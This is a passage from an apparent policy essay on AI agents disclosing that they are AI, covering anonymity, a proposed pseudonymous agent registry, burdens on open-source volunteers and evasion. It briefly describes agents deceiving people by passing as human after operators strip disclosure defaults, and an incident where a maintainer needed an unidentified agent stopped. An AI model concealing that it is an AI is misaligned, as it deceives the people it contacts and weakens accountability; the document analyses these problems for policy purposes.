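Nobody knows how many operators are careless and how many are running scams. If most are careless, changing the framework's default would do more than any of the new laws, and it could happen within weeks. It would do very little to stop scams. Fraud law and better-trained models seem more promising for those.

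### Anonymity

Some automated tools are useful because they don't identify themselves. Brown gives the example of a researcher checking whether a shop charges different people different prices. If every visit named the researcher and the study, the shop could change its behaviour. Journalists who investigate companies have the same problem.

Most of these tools read pages without writing to anyone, so a duty limited to agents that contact people would not cover them. As with AB 410, anonymity is a much stronger objection to requiring an agent to disclose whom it acts for than to requiring it to disclose that it is an AI.

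Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a compromise that came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would link it to a legally responsible person and issue a pseudonymous identifier. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the car's owner. A neutral third party would hold sensitive details and release them only through due process of law if the agent had caused harm.

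Such a registry would have suited Shambaugh, who needed someone to stop the agent more than he needed the operator's name. The registry could have forwarded his message to the operator without revealing who they were. If he had sued, a court could have ordered the registry to identify them.

One drawback of the compromise is that a registry of everyone who runs an agent would attract hackers, as well as governments that control their courts. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to collect as little data as possible and to have clear rules on who may use it. They also point out that people can copy, split and merge agents, so a registry would have to track which copy did what. Because their plan needs no new legislation, it would be easier to start, but an operator like MJ Rathbun's could ignore it.

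### The burden on open-source volunteers

OpenClaw has a foundation with paid staff, but many smaller frameworks depend on a few people working in their spare time. If legislators made these developers responsible for identity checks, detection tools and legal paperwork, some would probably stop publishing their software. Large companies would meet these requirements much more easily, so the rules could favour the agents they sell.

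Most of this burden is avoidable. Adding a line to a template and a label to a mail tool would take perhaps an afternoon. Governments or companies could build the software that connects agents to identity wallets, and volunteers could choose to include it. A law could also exempt small projects, or apply only to software that people can run as a finished assistant.

Like framework developers, the maintainers who receive agents' contributions are often volunteers. When a framework leaves out disclosure, maintainers have to work out for themselves whether they are dealing with a person. Maintainers far outnumber framework developers, so a small duty on the developers would save maintainers a lot of work.

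### Evasion

A determined deceiver can delete the default, retrain a downloadable model, leave out the identifier and ignore the law. Nguyen and colleagues are even more pessimistic about accountability. They found 17 of their 20 conditions for "unaccountability" in OpenClaw, and argue that no effort can make anyone answerable while the arrangement that creates those conditions remains. This is a reason not to rely on operators' goodwill. It is a weaker argument against a registry that platforms require agents to use, because such a registry would change the arrangement by putting an answerable person behind each registered agent.

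A working disclosure default could be worth having even if some operators removed it. An operator who had deleted the disclosure line could no longer claim that they had never thought about it. If investigators could obtain the files, that would make deception easier to prove under laws such as California's BOT Act, which require an intent to mislead.

Wider disclosure could make the remaining deceptive agents more convincing. If most agents disclosed that they were AI, people might assume that anyone who didn't was human. Platforms could reduce this risk by telling users that an account without a label may still be an AI.
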